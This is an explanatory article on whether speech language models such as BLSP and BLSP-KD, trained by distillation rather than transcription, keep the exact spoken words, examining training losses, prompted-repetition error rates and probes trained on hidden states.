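# Do speech language models keep the exact words they hear if they were never trained to transcribe? Evidence from probes on hidden states

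## How a speech language model can be trained without learning to transcribe

A speech language model is a text language model that accepts recorded speech as input. Given a recording and a typed instruction such as "translate this into German", it answers in text. An older design, the cascade, does much the same job in two steps. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) first turns the recording into a written transcript, and an ordinary text model then processes that transcript. Anyone can inspect the intermediate transcript, whereas a speech language model has only lists of numbers between the recording and the answer, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they still contain the speaker's exact words.

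There is serious reason to doubt that a speech language model keeps the exact words it hears if it never had to produce a transcript in training. Developers taught such models to respond to a recording as the text model responds to the transcript, and a model could conceivably do that from the gist alone, losing some of the exact words or their order. In the central experiment, reported in *BLSP-KD*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a small extra network to read the words back out of such a model's internal states and recovered them with about 4% errors. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on how the model was built and what its training left out.

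### Encoder, adapter and language model

Speech language models usually have three parts. One of them, the speech encoder, is a network that turns audio into a sequence of vectors. Many developers use the encoder half of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The table of models in *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) lists this encoder, in various sizes, for SALMONN, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and many others. In ordinary use, Whisper's other half, the decoder, writes the transcript from the encoder's vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that Whisper measures the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and that an early layer halves that rate. The encoder therefore produces one vector every 20 milliseconds, or 50 per second.

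The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding) and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, drawing on the positions before it. The vector that a layer produces at a position is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

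The adapter is a smaller network between the encoder and the language model. It maps the encoder's vectors into the space of the language model's word embeddings, so that they can take the place of text. The adapter's output is the language model's input, and is called layer 0 because none of the language model's own layers has processed it yet. Developers often train only the adapter and freeze the encoder and the language model, which means that their weights don't change during training.

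A probe is a separate network that researchers train to predict something, here the transcript, from the hidden states of a frozen model. If the probe works on recordings it was not trained on, the hidden states contain enough information to recover the transcript, though some of the accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned.

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "She put the red cup down" and the system wrote "She put a red cup", the transcript has one substitution ("a" for "the") and one deletion ("down") against six words. The WER is 2/6, or 33%, although most of the meaning is preserved. Because insertions count as errors, the WER can exceed 100%. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook,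 gives the example of a telephone utterance with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion over 13 words, for a WER of 76.9%. The WER gives every word equal weight and counts harmless formatting differences as errors unless the text is standardised first. Radford and colleagues found that standardisation cut the WER by up to half on several datasets.

### What went wrong with transcription as the target

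Recordings with transcripts exist in large quantities, because speech recognition has needed them for years. The obvious way to train an adapter on them is to make the model write the transcript. With $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens of the transcript, $\mathbf{s}$ for the speech vectors that come out of the adapter and $I$ for the instruction, the ASR loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ASR}} = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid I, \mathbf{s}, x_{<i})$$

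where $\theta$ stands for the adapter's weights. For the example sentence the targets are "She", then "put", then "the", and so on. The loss is low when the model gives each of these words a high probability at its turn.

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2023), largely the group that wrote the 2024 paper, first tried training the adapter on ASR in *BLSP* ("bootstrapping language-speech pre-training"). The resulting model transcribed well. Its WER was 3.7% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of read audiobooks, compared with 3.4% for the full Whisper-small recogniser, and 4.5% on recordings of TED talks. But it failed the other tests. Its BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation, out of 100) was 0.0 on two translation test sets, and its accuracy was 0.0 on three classification tests where the instruction asked for a speaker's intent or sentiment. ChatGPT judged its answers to 1,460 questions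 about recordings and accepted none.

Although the language model's weights had not changed, the adapter's vectors are part of its input, and input can steer a model just as an instruction can. An adapter trained only on transcription can learn to produce vectors that carry the words and also push the language model to transcribe them. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the hidden states. They gave the model the same recording under four instructions (continue the text, classify its tone, transcribe, translate) and compared the last layer's hidden states right before the answer began. The average cosine similarity between them, where 1 means pointing in the same direction, was between 0.991 and 0.997, so the instruction made almost no difference to these states. Training with 100 phrasings of the transcription instruction, written by GPT-4, did not fix the problem.

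Other groups had the same problem. In *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, Held, Li and colleagues (2024) treat it as the main obstacle to using speech recognition data, because a model fine-tuned on that one task "forgets" the others.

Later work, however, found that a model trained only to transcribe can still do other tasks, depending on its design and the order of its training inputs. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *AlignFormer*, also froze the language model and trained on transcription alone. Their model followed new instructions nearly 100% of the time if the audio came before the instruction in training. With the instruction first, as in BLSP, the average was 46%, or 15% with a plainer adapter. Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *DirectSpeech2LLM*, tied the speech vectors to the language model's vocabulary by scoring each one on its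 distance from the model's own token embeddings. Their model was trained to transcribe 960 hours of English and had no training in translation, yet it translated English speech into German at 19.02 BLEU, compared with about 20 for a cascade. When they replaced the distance scoring with an ordinary learned output layer, the score fell to 1.30.

So the problem seems to come more from the adapter's freedom to put task cues into its vectors than from the transcription target itself. That weakens the case for avoiding the ASR loss if the aim is a useful product. BLSP and its successor are still interesting here because their training left out the transcription target, which makes it possible to study what happens to the words without it.

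### Imitating the response to a transcript

BLSP instead used the transcript as a second input. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if speech vectors are a good substitute for the words, the language model should behave the same way whether it receives the recording or the transcript. They call this "behaviour alignment", and it takes two steps.

First the text model gets a transcript and an instruction to continue it in fewer than 40 words. Given "She put the red cup down", it might write "and wiped away the ring it had left on the table". Then the recording replaces the transcript, the instruction stays, and training adjusts the adapter so that the model gives a high probability to that same continuation. Writing $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the continuation,

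$$\ell_{\text{CE}}^{\text{resp}} = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid \mathbf{s}, y_{<j})$$

with the instruction left out of the notation. The form is the same as that of the ASR loss. Only the target text has changed, from what the speaker said to what the text model wrote next. "Cup" and "red" are nowhere among the targets unless the continuation happens to reuse them.

The original BLSP joined the Whisper-small encoder to Llama-2-7B, which had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 written instructions. The adapter, made of three convolution layers and a small bottleneck, shortened the sequence of speech vectors eightfold. Training made one pass through 8.8 million pairs of recordings and continuations. This time the instruction did matter. Hidden states for the same recording under different instructions had similarities between 0.28 and 0.75. Those for a recording and its transcript under the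 same instruction had similarities between 0.79 and 0.90, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 with the ASR-trained adapter. ChatGPT accepted 88.5% of the answers.

One variant in the same paper was trained on nine parts continuation data and one part repetition data, where the target is the transcript. This variant learned to transcribe, so its results are not evidence about models that did not.

Imitation of this kind may preserve little lexical detail. *AzeroS* (2026) holds that when training optimises a system for a single instruction, such as "Transcribe", the audio layers extract only what the task needs and discard the rest, including emotion and speaker identity. If that is right, continuation training should discard exact wording, since a continuation rarely depends on whether the speaker said "cup" or "mug". Wang and colleagues write in their limitations section that continuation training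 "tends to align speech and text at a semantic level" and so captures less phonetic detail.

### Matching whole distributions

The 2024 successor, BLSP-KD, keeps the same idea but changes the loss to one based on knowledge distillation (KD), which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Here the same language model serves as both. It reads the transcript as the teacher and receives speech vectors as the student, and the adapter is trained to make the two sets of output probabilities match.

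Wang and colleagues had two complaints about BLSP. A single written continuation is one sample of what the text model might have said, and training on it throws away the probabilities of everything else. And the comparison starts only when the response does, so the stretch in which the model takes in the recording goes unsupervised. The response KL loss deals with the lost probabilities:

$$\ell_{\text{KL}}^{\text{resp}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{y} p(y \mid \mathbf{x}, y_{<j}) \, \log p_\theta(y \mid \mathbf{s}, y_{<j})$$

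The inner sum runs over every token $y$ in the vocabulary, where $p$ is the teacher's probability for $y$ and $p_\theta$ is the student's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Strictly, the formula is a cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence by a term that depends only on the teacher. Adjusting the adapter cannot change that term, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the divergence.

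The input KL loss does the same along the input itself:

$$\ell_{\text{KL}}^{\text{input}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{x} p(x \mid x_{<i}) \, \log p_\theta(x \mid \mathbf{s}_{<i})$$

A language model predicts the next token at every position, including the positions in its input text. Normally nobody looks at the predictions on the input. The input KL loss compares the model's predictions on the transcript with its predictions on the recording, position by position. It needs only recordings and transcripts, without continuations or instructions.

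The table uses the example sentence again and assumes that each word is one token. The likely next words are invented, but they are the sort a language model predicts.

| Speech vectors received so far | Text the teacher has read | Target: the teacher's prediction, e.g. | Word that really came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| [She] | She | was, had, said | put |
| [She] [put] | She put | her, the, on | the |
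| [She] [put] [the] | She put the | book, phone, baby | red |
| [She] [put] [the] [red] | She put the red | dress, one, pen | cup |
| [She] [put] [the] [red] [cup] | She put the red cup | on, down, back | down |

The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word, so the target is never the word just spoken or the word that actually follows. Suppose the speaker says "She put the red cup down", and after "cup" the teacher gives "on" a probability of 0.5, "down" 0.3 and "back" 0.2. A student with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. A student with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.25, which is worse, even though it gave twice the probability to "down", the word the speaker actually said. If the target were the actual next word, the loss would be lower for the second student.

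The response comes after the last speech vector, and from there on training uses the response KL loss. The teacher receives the transcript and the beginning of its own continuation ("and wiped away the"), while the student receives the recording and the same beginning. Both then predict the next token.

Training therefore rewards keeping exact words only indirectly. The vector for "red" has to make the model predict things that are red at every later position where the colour still affects the prediction. Words that change what is likely to follow must stay distinguishable, but "cup" and "mug" lead to nearly the same predictions, so confusing them would raise either loss only slightly. The input KL loss should be the stricter of the two because it applies at each word of the recording, and function words such as "the" and "a" change the very next prediction even when they hardly change the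 eventual response. These expectations come from the formulas, and how much detail survives in practice has to be measured.

The method works for teaching a model to follow spoken instructions. Wang and colleagues report an average of 22.0 BLEU for translation from English speech into seven languages when training with both losses, and 21.2 with the input KL loss alone. BLSP, retrained on the same encoder and language model, scored 20.1. A cascade with the same encoder and adapter design, but with the adapter trained on the ASR loss, scored 20.9. A cascade with the complete Whisper recogniser scored highest, at 24.3.

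*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) groups BLSP-KD with DiVA and SALAD as one family and extends the distillation to models that also answer in speech.

### Cutting speech into one vector per token

Unlike the response loss, the input KL loss requires the speech sequence to line up with text tokens. Comparing predictions after "She put the", for example, requires a position in the speech sequence where the model has taken in exactly those three tokens. Whisper's encoder doesn't provide this alignment, because it produces fifty vectors a second whatever the speaker says. An adapter that shortens the sequence by a fixed ratio doesn't either, because it still produces more vectors for slow speech than for fast speech with the same words.

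BLSP-KD's adapter, the CFormer, solves this with continuous integrate-and-fire (CIF), a mechanism that *CIF* (Dong and Xu, 2019) introduced for speech recognition. CIF gives each incoming vector a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of a token it contributes. It adds up the weights from left to right, and whenever the total reaches 1, it emits the weighted sum of the vectors gathered so far and starts the next sum. A vector that straddles the boundary contributes to both sums.

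Dong and Xu give an example with weights 0.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The first two add up to 1.1, which is over the threshold, so the second vector splits: 0.8 of it completes the first output and 0.1 goes to the second. The outputs are

$$c_1 = 0.2\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2, \qquad c_2 = 0.1\,h_2 + 0.6\,h_3 + 0.3\,h_4$$

and the remaining 0.3 of the fourth vector, with the 0.1 of the fifth, waits for more.

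In the CFormer the weights come from a single number, the last element of each vector, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The weights should sum to the number of tokens in the transcript, $n$, and a separate count loss trains them to:

$$\ell_{\text{CIF}} = \frac{\left|\sum_i \alpha_i - n\right|}{n}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the raw weight of vector $i$. If the weights for the six-token sentence add up to 5.4, the loss is 0.6/6, or 0.1. During training the adapter also rescales the weights, here by 6/5.4, so that exactly six vectors come out and the comparison with the transcript can go ahead. In use there is no transcript and no rescaling, and the adapter has to rely on its own count.

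Four transformer layers come before the CIF step and four come after it, all with the same design as Whisper's encoder. In that design, every position can use information from the whole recording, including later parts. The vector for "put" may therefore also contain information about "the" and "red", even though each token has its own vector. This makes it harder to determine where a given word is stored, but it does not prevent testing whether the sequence as a whole contains the words.

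Wang and colleagues used the encoder of Whisper-large-v2 and the language model Qwen-7B-chat, and in most experiments froze both and trained only the CFormer. The data were 1.9 million recordings with transcripts, about 3,000 hours in total, from three public speech recognition collections (LibriSpeech, GigaSpeech and Common Voice). They trained on them for three passes. Three versions with the CFormer are relevant to lexical detail. One was trained with the response KL loss, one with the input KL loss, and one with both, and all three also used the count loss. The comparison is the cascade's ASR-trained adapter, which has the same design and was trained on the same recordings.

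In two further versions, the encoder was also trained. One of these also adapted the language model, using extra weights that act only on speech positions, so its handling of text did not change. Neither version was probed for words.

### What "not trained on the ASR task" covers

Wang and colleagues say their models capture lexical details "despite not being trained on the ASR task". This is literally true of the adapter's losses: none has a term whose target is the current word or the whole transcript, so the language model was never trained to transcribe recordings.

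The phrase means no more than that, because transcripts were present throughout training in the teacher's input. Every target distribution in the table above came from a model that had been given the correct words, and a different transcript would have produced different targets. The adapter learned from 3,000 hours of transcribed speech, the same material a recogniser would have used, but its targets were the predictions the teacher made from the transcripts.

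The transcripts also supplied the token counts. Part of speech recognition is working out how many tokens a recording contains and roughly where each one ends, and the count loss trains this directly. The count also depends a little on which words the speaker used, because the language model's vocabulary breaks rare words into several pieces and keeps common ones whole. CIF works strictly from left to right, so the order of the tokens doesn't have to be learned.

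Some relatives of BLSP-KD are trained more directly on the words. DiVA (Held and colleagues) has one loss that matches the model's state just before its response, similar to the response KL loss, and another that pulls the last speech vectors towards the embeddings of the transcript's tokens. Each token has its own embedding, so the second loss nearly specifies the current word at layer 0, even though the model never writes it out. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (Gopal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both losses in a version for six languages with about 5,900 hours of speech. Finding the words inside one of these models would be less surprising than finding them in BLSP-KD, and a finding from either kind of model can't be assumed to hold for the other.

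The largest qualification is that the encoder comes from Whisper, which OpenAI trained to predict transcripts. The training data was 680,000 hours of audio, including 117,000 hours in languages other than English and 125,000 hours for translation into English. The encoder was trained together with the decoder, so it learned to produce vectors that help the decoder write down words. The large-v2 version went through 2.5 times as many passes over the data as the original. The adapter's 3,000 hours of training data are less than half a percent of Whisper's 680,000.

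Some speech language models do not start from a speech recogniser. SALAD, described in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), uses a frozen encoder, Mimi, whose vectors hold low-level phonetic and acoustic information. An adapter with 122 million parameters does the remaining processing. Probing such a model for words would come closer to testing a model that was never trained on recognition.

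In BLSP-KD, the exact words were almost certainly recoverable from the encoder's output before it reached the adapter, because Whisper's own decoder transcribes LibriSpeech from the same encoder with a 2.8% error rate. Training could only affect whether the adapter and the language model preserved or lost those words. Separating the encoder's contribution from the adapter's requires further controls, such as running the same probe on the encoder's output alone.

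## Asking the model to repeat what it heard

The simplest way to find out whether a speech language model has kept the words is to ask it to repeat them, which is called prompted transcription. For both BLSP and BLSP-KD, Wang and colleagues gave the model a recording with the typed instruction "Please repeat the following words" and computed the WER of its answer. Only the BLSP variant with repetition data had been trained on this task.

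In the 2023 experiments, BLSP had an error rate of 10.4% on LibriSpeech test-clean, the easier half of LibriSpeech's test recordings, and 23.1% on TED-LIUM 3, a set of TED talks from outside its training data. More training of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because performance on the talks levelled off after about 6 million of the 8.8 million training examples.

When asked to repeat what it heard, BLSP got a tenth of the words wrong in audiobooks and nearly a quarter in talks, but it may not have lost all of those words. Wang and colleagues also gave the language model the correct written transcript with the same instruction. It still got 5.6% of the words wrong on the LibriSpeech audiobooks and 14.5% on the talks, and all of those errors came from bad copying because the transcript contained every word.

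The table gives the WER on test-clean from both papers. "Alone" means the recogniser's own transcript, and "prompted" means the language model's answer to the repeat instruction. Wang and colleagues trained the comparable recogniser to transcribe, using the same encoder and adapter design as their speech model.

| Input to the language model | 2023, alone | 2023, prompted | 2024, alone | 2024, prompted |
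|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Whisper's transcript | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Comparable recogniser's transcript | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Speech, BLSP | – | 10.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Speech, BLSP with one tenth repetition data | – | 6.4 | – | – |
| Speech, BLSP-KD, response KL loss | – | – | – | 10.3 |
| Speech, BLSP-KD, input KL loss | – | – | – | 12.1 |
| Speech, BLSP-KD, both losses | – | – | – | 9.5 |

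In the 2023 columns, BLSP repeats speech slightly better than the same language model repeats the comparable recogniser's transcript (10.4% error against 10.8%). On those numbers alone, the language model's copying mistakes could account for the whole gap between BLSP and the recogniser.

### What a little repetition data changed

When one tenth of the training examples had the transcript as their target, BLSP's error rate fell to 6.4% on LibriSpeech and 8.1% on the talks. The 8.1% is well below the language model's 14.5% error rate when it copied the correct transcripts of the same talks.

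The language model was frozen, and the adapter processes only the sound, not the instruction, so the improvement must come from the speech vectors. Wang and colleagues suggest that repetition data helps the adapter capture finer lexical detail. The vectors may also have contained the words already, and the adapter could have learned to make the language model copy them more literally, much as the adapter trained only on transcription led the model to transcribe everything.

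Some of the variant's gain in repeating speech probably came from better copying, because clearer words alone should not make speech easier to copy than a correct written transcript. But the variant also improved on tasks where copying doesn't help, as one would expect if more of the spoken words were reaching the model. Its BLEU score rose from 12.3 to 14.9 on one translation set and from 12.7 to 13.8 on another, and its accuracy on one test of speakers' intent rose from 60.9% to 77.5%.

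### Why the copying errors cannot be subtracted

BLSP-KD uses Qwen-7B-chat, which copies text much better than the language model in BLSP. The three versions of BLSP-KD still had error rates between 9.5% and 12.1% when asked to repeat what they heard, while the comparable recogniser had 5.4% and Whisper had 2.8%.

The version trained with only the input KL loss did worst, although that loss should constrain individual words more strictly. It was also the only one of the three trained without any typed instructions, which may have hurt it on a test that requires following one.

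Judging by the written baselines, Qwen adds an estimated 1.5 points of error when it copies the correct transcript, 1.1 when it copies the comparable recogniser's output and 0.4 when it copies Whisper's. Subtracting these from the best BLSP-KD score leaves 8.0%, 8.4% or 9.1%, all well above 5.4%. Wang and colleagues also attribute part of the difference to imperfect instruction following and note that "a significant gap remains".

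This subtraction gives too low an error rate every time it is checked on the cascades, where the true rate is known. Whisper's prompted score in 2024 was 3.2%. Subtracting the 1.5 points for copying leaves 1.7%, but Whisper's transcript had 2.8% errors. The comparable recogniser comes out at 5.0% instead of 5.4%, and with the 2023 figures Whisper comes out at 0.3% instead of 3.4%. The estimates are probably too low because the errors overlap. If the recogniser gets a word wrong and the language model then rewrites the phrase around it, the WER counts that word only once. The language model may also repair some of the recogniser's mistakes.

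A more serious problem is that all these baselines measure how well the language model copies *text*. The model may follow instructions less well when given speech vectors, which are less familiar input. BLSP's results hint at this. Between the two papers, the error when copying correct text fell from 5.6% to 1.5% and the encoder became larger, but BLSP's prompted score only fell from 10.4% to 10.1%. The comparison isn't clean, since the 2024 training set was much smaller. Still, if copying added a fixed amount of error, the score should have dropped by several points.

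In *SpeechMapper*, Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu (2026) tested how small errors in the input vectors affect language models. They added random noise to every dimension of the embeddings of correct transcripts, then told the model to repeat the sentence. Noise between 0.001 and 0.009 made almost no difference. Noise ten times larger raised the WER of Llama-3.1-8B from 1.6% to 180%, and that of EuroLLM-9B from 3.8% to 13.4%. A WER of 180% means that Llama wrote a lot of text that wasn't in the sentence.

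The words were probably still identifiable. Independent noise across 4,096 dimensions largely averages out when one compares whole vectors, so looking up the nearest word embedding might well have recovered them, but the experiment measured only the model's repetition of the words.

DiVA shows that a model can take in speech and ignore the typed instruction. Held and colleagues trained a version of DiVA without the loss that pulls speech vectors towards the transcript's embeddings. This version answered spoken questions nearly as well as the full model, scoring 52.6 against 55.2. But when given a typed instruction to translate, it replied in the right language only 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the full model. Mostly it replied to whatever the speaker had said. If asked to repeat the words, it would presumably have done the same, and its word error rate would have been very high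 however well it had taken them in.

A model trained on transcription can still answer a spoken command instead of transcribing it. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language and Instruction Following Capabilities of Audio Language Models*, Manakul, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a Thai and English model whose first training stage included a lot of transcription. After they fine-tuned it on a broad mixture of tasks, including replying to spoken instructions, its word error rate (WER) on Thai recordings rose from 13.5% to 19.1%. They noticed that it sometimes answered commands it was supposed to transcribe. Adding about 19,000 spoken commands to the training data, with transcripts as targets, lowered the WER to 16.9%. A model that answers a command has understood at least the gist of it, but the answer still counts as a failed transcript when the WER is calculated.

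### Scores from other systems

Three other systems come close enough to BLSP-KD's training to be worth comparing. None of them gives a clean replication.

SpeechMapper is trained in two stages, and only the second uses a transcription loss. In the first, Mohapatra and colleagues train a projector (their name for the adapter) on 960 hours of LibriSpeech recordings to produce vectors that match the language model's embeddings of the transcript. The language model doesn't run during this stage. Like the embedding loss in DiVA, this target ties the vectors to the transcript more directly than anything in BLSP-KD does. The speech encoder comes from SeamlessM4T, which was trained for speech recognition and translation.

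After this first stage, the prompted WER on test-clean was 9.4% with Llama-3.1-8B and 21.5% with EuroLLM-9B. Mohapatra and colleagues attributed EuroLLM's higher error rate mainly to its habit of writing several lines when asked for a short answer. They then trained the projector on transcription for 1,000 steps with the language model frozen, which took about an hour and a half on one GPU. WER fell to 2.9% for both systems, about as good as SeamlessM4T's own recogniser.

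The first stage had taken 2 million steps, so the projector probably didn't learn most of the missing words in the last thousand. I expect much of the change was in how the language model responded to the vectors. But the second stage did change the projector's weights, so it could have added lexical detail as well.

Held and colleagues report no transcription score for DiVA. Manakul and colleagues tested it themselves and found a WER of 30.3% on LibriSpeech test-other, the harder half of the test recordings. Two models with transcription in their training, SALMONN and Qwen-Audio, made 5.8% and 6.9%. (SpeechMapper's first stage scored 12.0% and 24.0% on the same recordings.)

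In the same evaluation, however, DiVA was the best model at responding to spoken English instructions. GPT-4o, the judge, gave it 6.8 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for SALMONN and 1.1 for Qwen-Audio. A model that had really lost three words in ten would be unlikely to do this well, but it could, since the gist is often enough to answer a question.

The third system, which Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in *AudioChatLlama*, is the closest to the original BLSP. They trained an audio encoder so that a frozen Llama-2-chat would give the same response to a recording as it had given to the transcript. The encoder had already been trained for speech recognition with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that lets a network learn to transcribe without labels for when each word occurs.

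Some of the target responses also repeat the transcript. For example, Llama's reply to a sentence about a man called Raniero begins by restating almost the whole sentence. So even training on responses can include some accidental transcription, at least when the language model produces wordy responses.

Fathullah and colleagues report no WER for AudioChatLlama. Manakul and colleagues say that typed instructions can't steer it to other tasks. If so, prompting it to repeat what it heard would be of little use. Fathullah and colleagues instead measured how well the model predicted the response that Llama gives to the correct transcript, using perplexity, where lower is better and 1 is perfect. On audiobooks, AudioChatLlama scored 1.544, a cascade whose recogniser made 7.5% errors scored 1.575, and the correct transcript scored 1.383. By this measure, the speech vectors were slightly more useful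 than a transcript with 7.5% errors, but this is weak evidence of how many exact words they contained.

One of AudioChatLlama's mistakes is more informative about whether it keeps the exact words. When a speaker asked about the historian Joseph Scaliger, it described the economist Joseph Schumpeter. The cascade's recogniser had transcribed the question perfectly. Poor repetition can't explain AudioChatLlama's error, because the speaker hadn't asked it to repeat the question. Either the vectors didn't distinguish the two names, or they did and the language model still used the wrong one.

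### Lost words and unwritten words

The SpeechMapper paper prints examples of what went wrong when the language models tried to repeat a recording. Some of them are shortened here.

| Speaker's words | Model's output |
|---|---|
| i am from the cutter | i'm from the cutter |
| paul an apostle not of men et cetera | the first six words, then the rest of the Bible verse |
| then leave with the caravan | i rephrased the text in its entirety |
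| this was your plan | this was my plan |
| fairly straightforward narrative | quite straightforward narrative |
| he met peter fluck | he met peter flfl |

The first two errors are almost no evidence of lost words. "I'm" is a harmless contraction but counts as two errors. The Bible verse produced a WER of 212.5%, and Mohapatra and colleagues found that language models also complete passages like this when given the correct written transcript. The third output isn't an attempt at the sentence. In another case, the model repeated "her sister" until it reached its output limit, which produced a WER of 1,367% on one short sentence. A few answers like that can noticeably raise the average for a whole test set.

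"Peter flfl" looks more like a real loss, and Mohapatra and colleagues say the projector can't handle names that weren't in its training data. But the prompt can make such errors worse. It included an instruction to ignore words that made no sense, and in one example the surname "maccarthy" disappeared from the output.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy on written text. Llama had an error rate of 1.4% on correct transcripts with one prompt and 0.1% with another that Mohapatra and colleagues had tuned for the task.

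The hardest case is when the model says "quite" for "fairly". Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the projector may have produced a vector between the two, losing the exact word before the language model received it. Or the vector may have preserved the exact word, and the language model paraphrased it. The output and the WER would be the same either way.

Correct words are easier to interpret. If the model writes "fairly" when the speaker said "fairly", then it kept the word, unless the language model guessed it from the context. A prompted WER of 9.5% is therefore decent evidence that BLSP-KD kept roughly nine words in ten. It doesn't show whether the model lost the other words or kept them without writing them down. To find out, Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the model's hidden states, and the probe made fewer than half as many errors as the prompted model did.

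## Training a small probe to reconstruct the transcript

Wang and colleagues froze the speech encoder, the adapter and the language model, then trained a two-layer transformer as a probe to reconstruct the correct transcript from the hidden states at one layer. In this test, the language model doesn't have to follow an instruction or copy anything, so its writing mistakes can't add to the error rate.

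Suppose the speaker says "She put the red cup down". If the adapter counts correctly, it outputs six vectors at layer 0. Each of the 32 layers of Qwen-7B-chat then computes six new hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. To probe layer 16, one runs the recording through the frozen model and keeps only the six hidden states from that layer. The probe uses them to reconstruct the sentence. If it outputs "She put the red cap down", a loss function penalises the difference from the transcript, and training adjusts the probe's weights to make "cup" more likely.

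Training changes only the probe's weights. If it could also change the adapter, the adapter would learn to transcribe, and the experiment would no longer measure the original model. Each layer needs its own probe, because a probe trained on one layer's hidden states generally doesn't work on another's. The score is the WER on LibriSpeech test-clean, the same recordings that Wang and colleagues used for prompted transcription.

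### What the probes recovered

The table lists the WER of every probe in the paper beside the prompted scores. Dashes mark layers that Wang and colleagues did not probe.

| Adapter trained with | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response KL loss | 6.9 | – | – | – | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| Input KL loss | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 12.1 |
| Both losses | 4.3 | – | – | – | 4.2 | 9.5 |

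Every probe made fewer errors than its model did when prompted to repeat the words. The lowest word error rate, 4.2%, came from the last layer of the version trained with both losses. That is about 2,200 errors in the 52,576 words of test-clean, compared with about 5,000 when the same model was prompted. Unless the probe filled in words missing from the hidden states, more than half of the prompted errors must have another cause.

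Of the two single-loss models, the input-KL model made about 950 more errors than the response-KL model when prompted, the worst result of the three models, but about 1,200 fewer when probed. Comparing the two by their prompted scores would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that response-KL training preserves more words.

Judging from the formulas, the input KL loss should be stricter than the response loss, and the probe scores are consistent with that. Even so, a probe recovered about 93% of the words from the version trained with the response loss alone, which is a lot given that something closer to the gist could have satisfied that loss.

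Adding the response loss to the input loss cut the prompted WER from 12.1% to 9.5%, but lowered the probe's WER by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The response loss therefore seems to have helped the model repeat words that were mostly in its hidden states already. One likely reason is that the input-KL version was trained without typed instructions. Throughout training, the version with both losses was given the instruction to continue the text, even when Wang and colleagues computed the input loss.

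The gap between the single-loss versions might depend on the probe. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023) compared frozen speech encoders by training several kinds of network on top of them, and the encoders' ranking depended heavily on the kind of network. The response-KL model may have lost more words, or it may store them in a form that two transformer layers have trouble reading.

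The table has no row for the original BLSP. All three probed versions use the CFormer and its count loss, so the experiment can't show how many words a probe could recover with an adapter that shortens speech by a fixed ratio.

### The comparison with a speech recogniser

Wang and colleagues compare the 4.2% with the 5.4% of their own recogniser, which has the same encoder and adapter design as BLSP-KD. Taken at face value, these figures mean that BLSP-KD kept more of the words than a model trained only to transcribe, though it was never trained to transcribe itself.

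The two systems aren't matched, though. The recogniser consists of the encoder and the adapter, and the 5.4% is the error rate of its own output. The 4.2% is the error rate of the probe, a second network trained on top of BLSP-KD. The recogniser has eight trained layers after the encoder, which are the adapter's transformer layers, while the probed system has ten. The two extra layers were also trained separately, with the transcript as the target, so BLSP-KD with the probe attached is itself a speech recogniser trained in two stages.

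The probe may also have had an advantage over the recogniser because of its training recordings. The recogniser's training data included audiobooks, podcasts, online videos and volunteers reading single sentences. The paper doesn't say which recordings were used to train the probe, but if they came only from LibriSpeech, they were the same kind of audiobooks as the test recordings, with transcripts that followed the same spelling conventions.

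The response-KL model's probes made 6.8% errors, 1.4 points more than the recogniser. If they had the same design and training as the best model's probes, then two extra layers and more training don't guarantee an error rate below the recogniser's 5.4% regardless of what the adapter has kept. These advantages could still account for the best model's whole 1.2-point lead. One test would be to freeze the recogniser, train the same probe on its adapter's output, and see whether the 5.4% also falls to about 4.2%. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

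The 5.4% standard is also undemanding. The best probe is still 1.4 points above the full Whisper recogniser's 2.8%, a difference of about 740 words on this test.

The claim that BLSP-KD holds more lexical detail than a comparable recogniser is therefore unproven. The narrower claim, that a probe can recover about 96% of the words in clean audiobooks from BLSP-KD's hidden states, doesn't depend on the recogniser.

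### What kind of probe it was

Wang and colleagues describe the probe as "a 2-layer transformer" that reconstructs the transcript, but they don't give its width, its loss function, its training data, how long they trained it, how it chooses its output words, or whether they trained any probe more than once. They also don't say whether a typed instruction came before the recording. An instruction would change the hidden states in every layer after layer 0, but not those at layer 0 itself, because the adapter processes only the sound.

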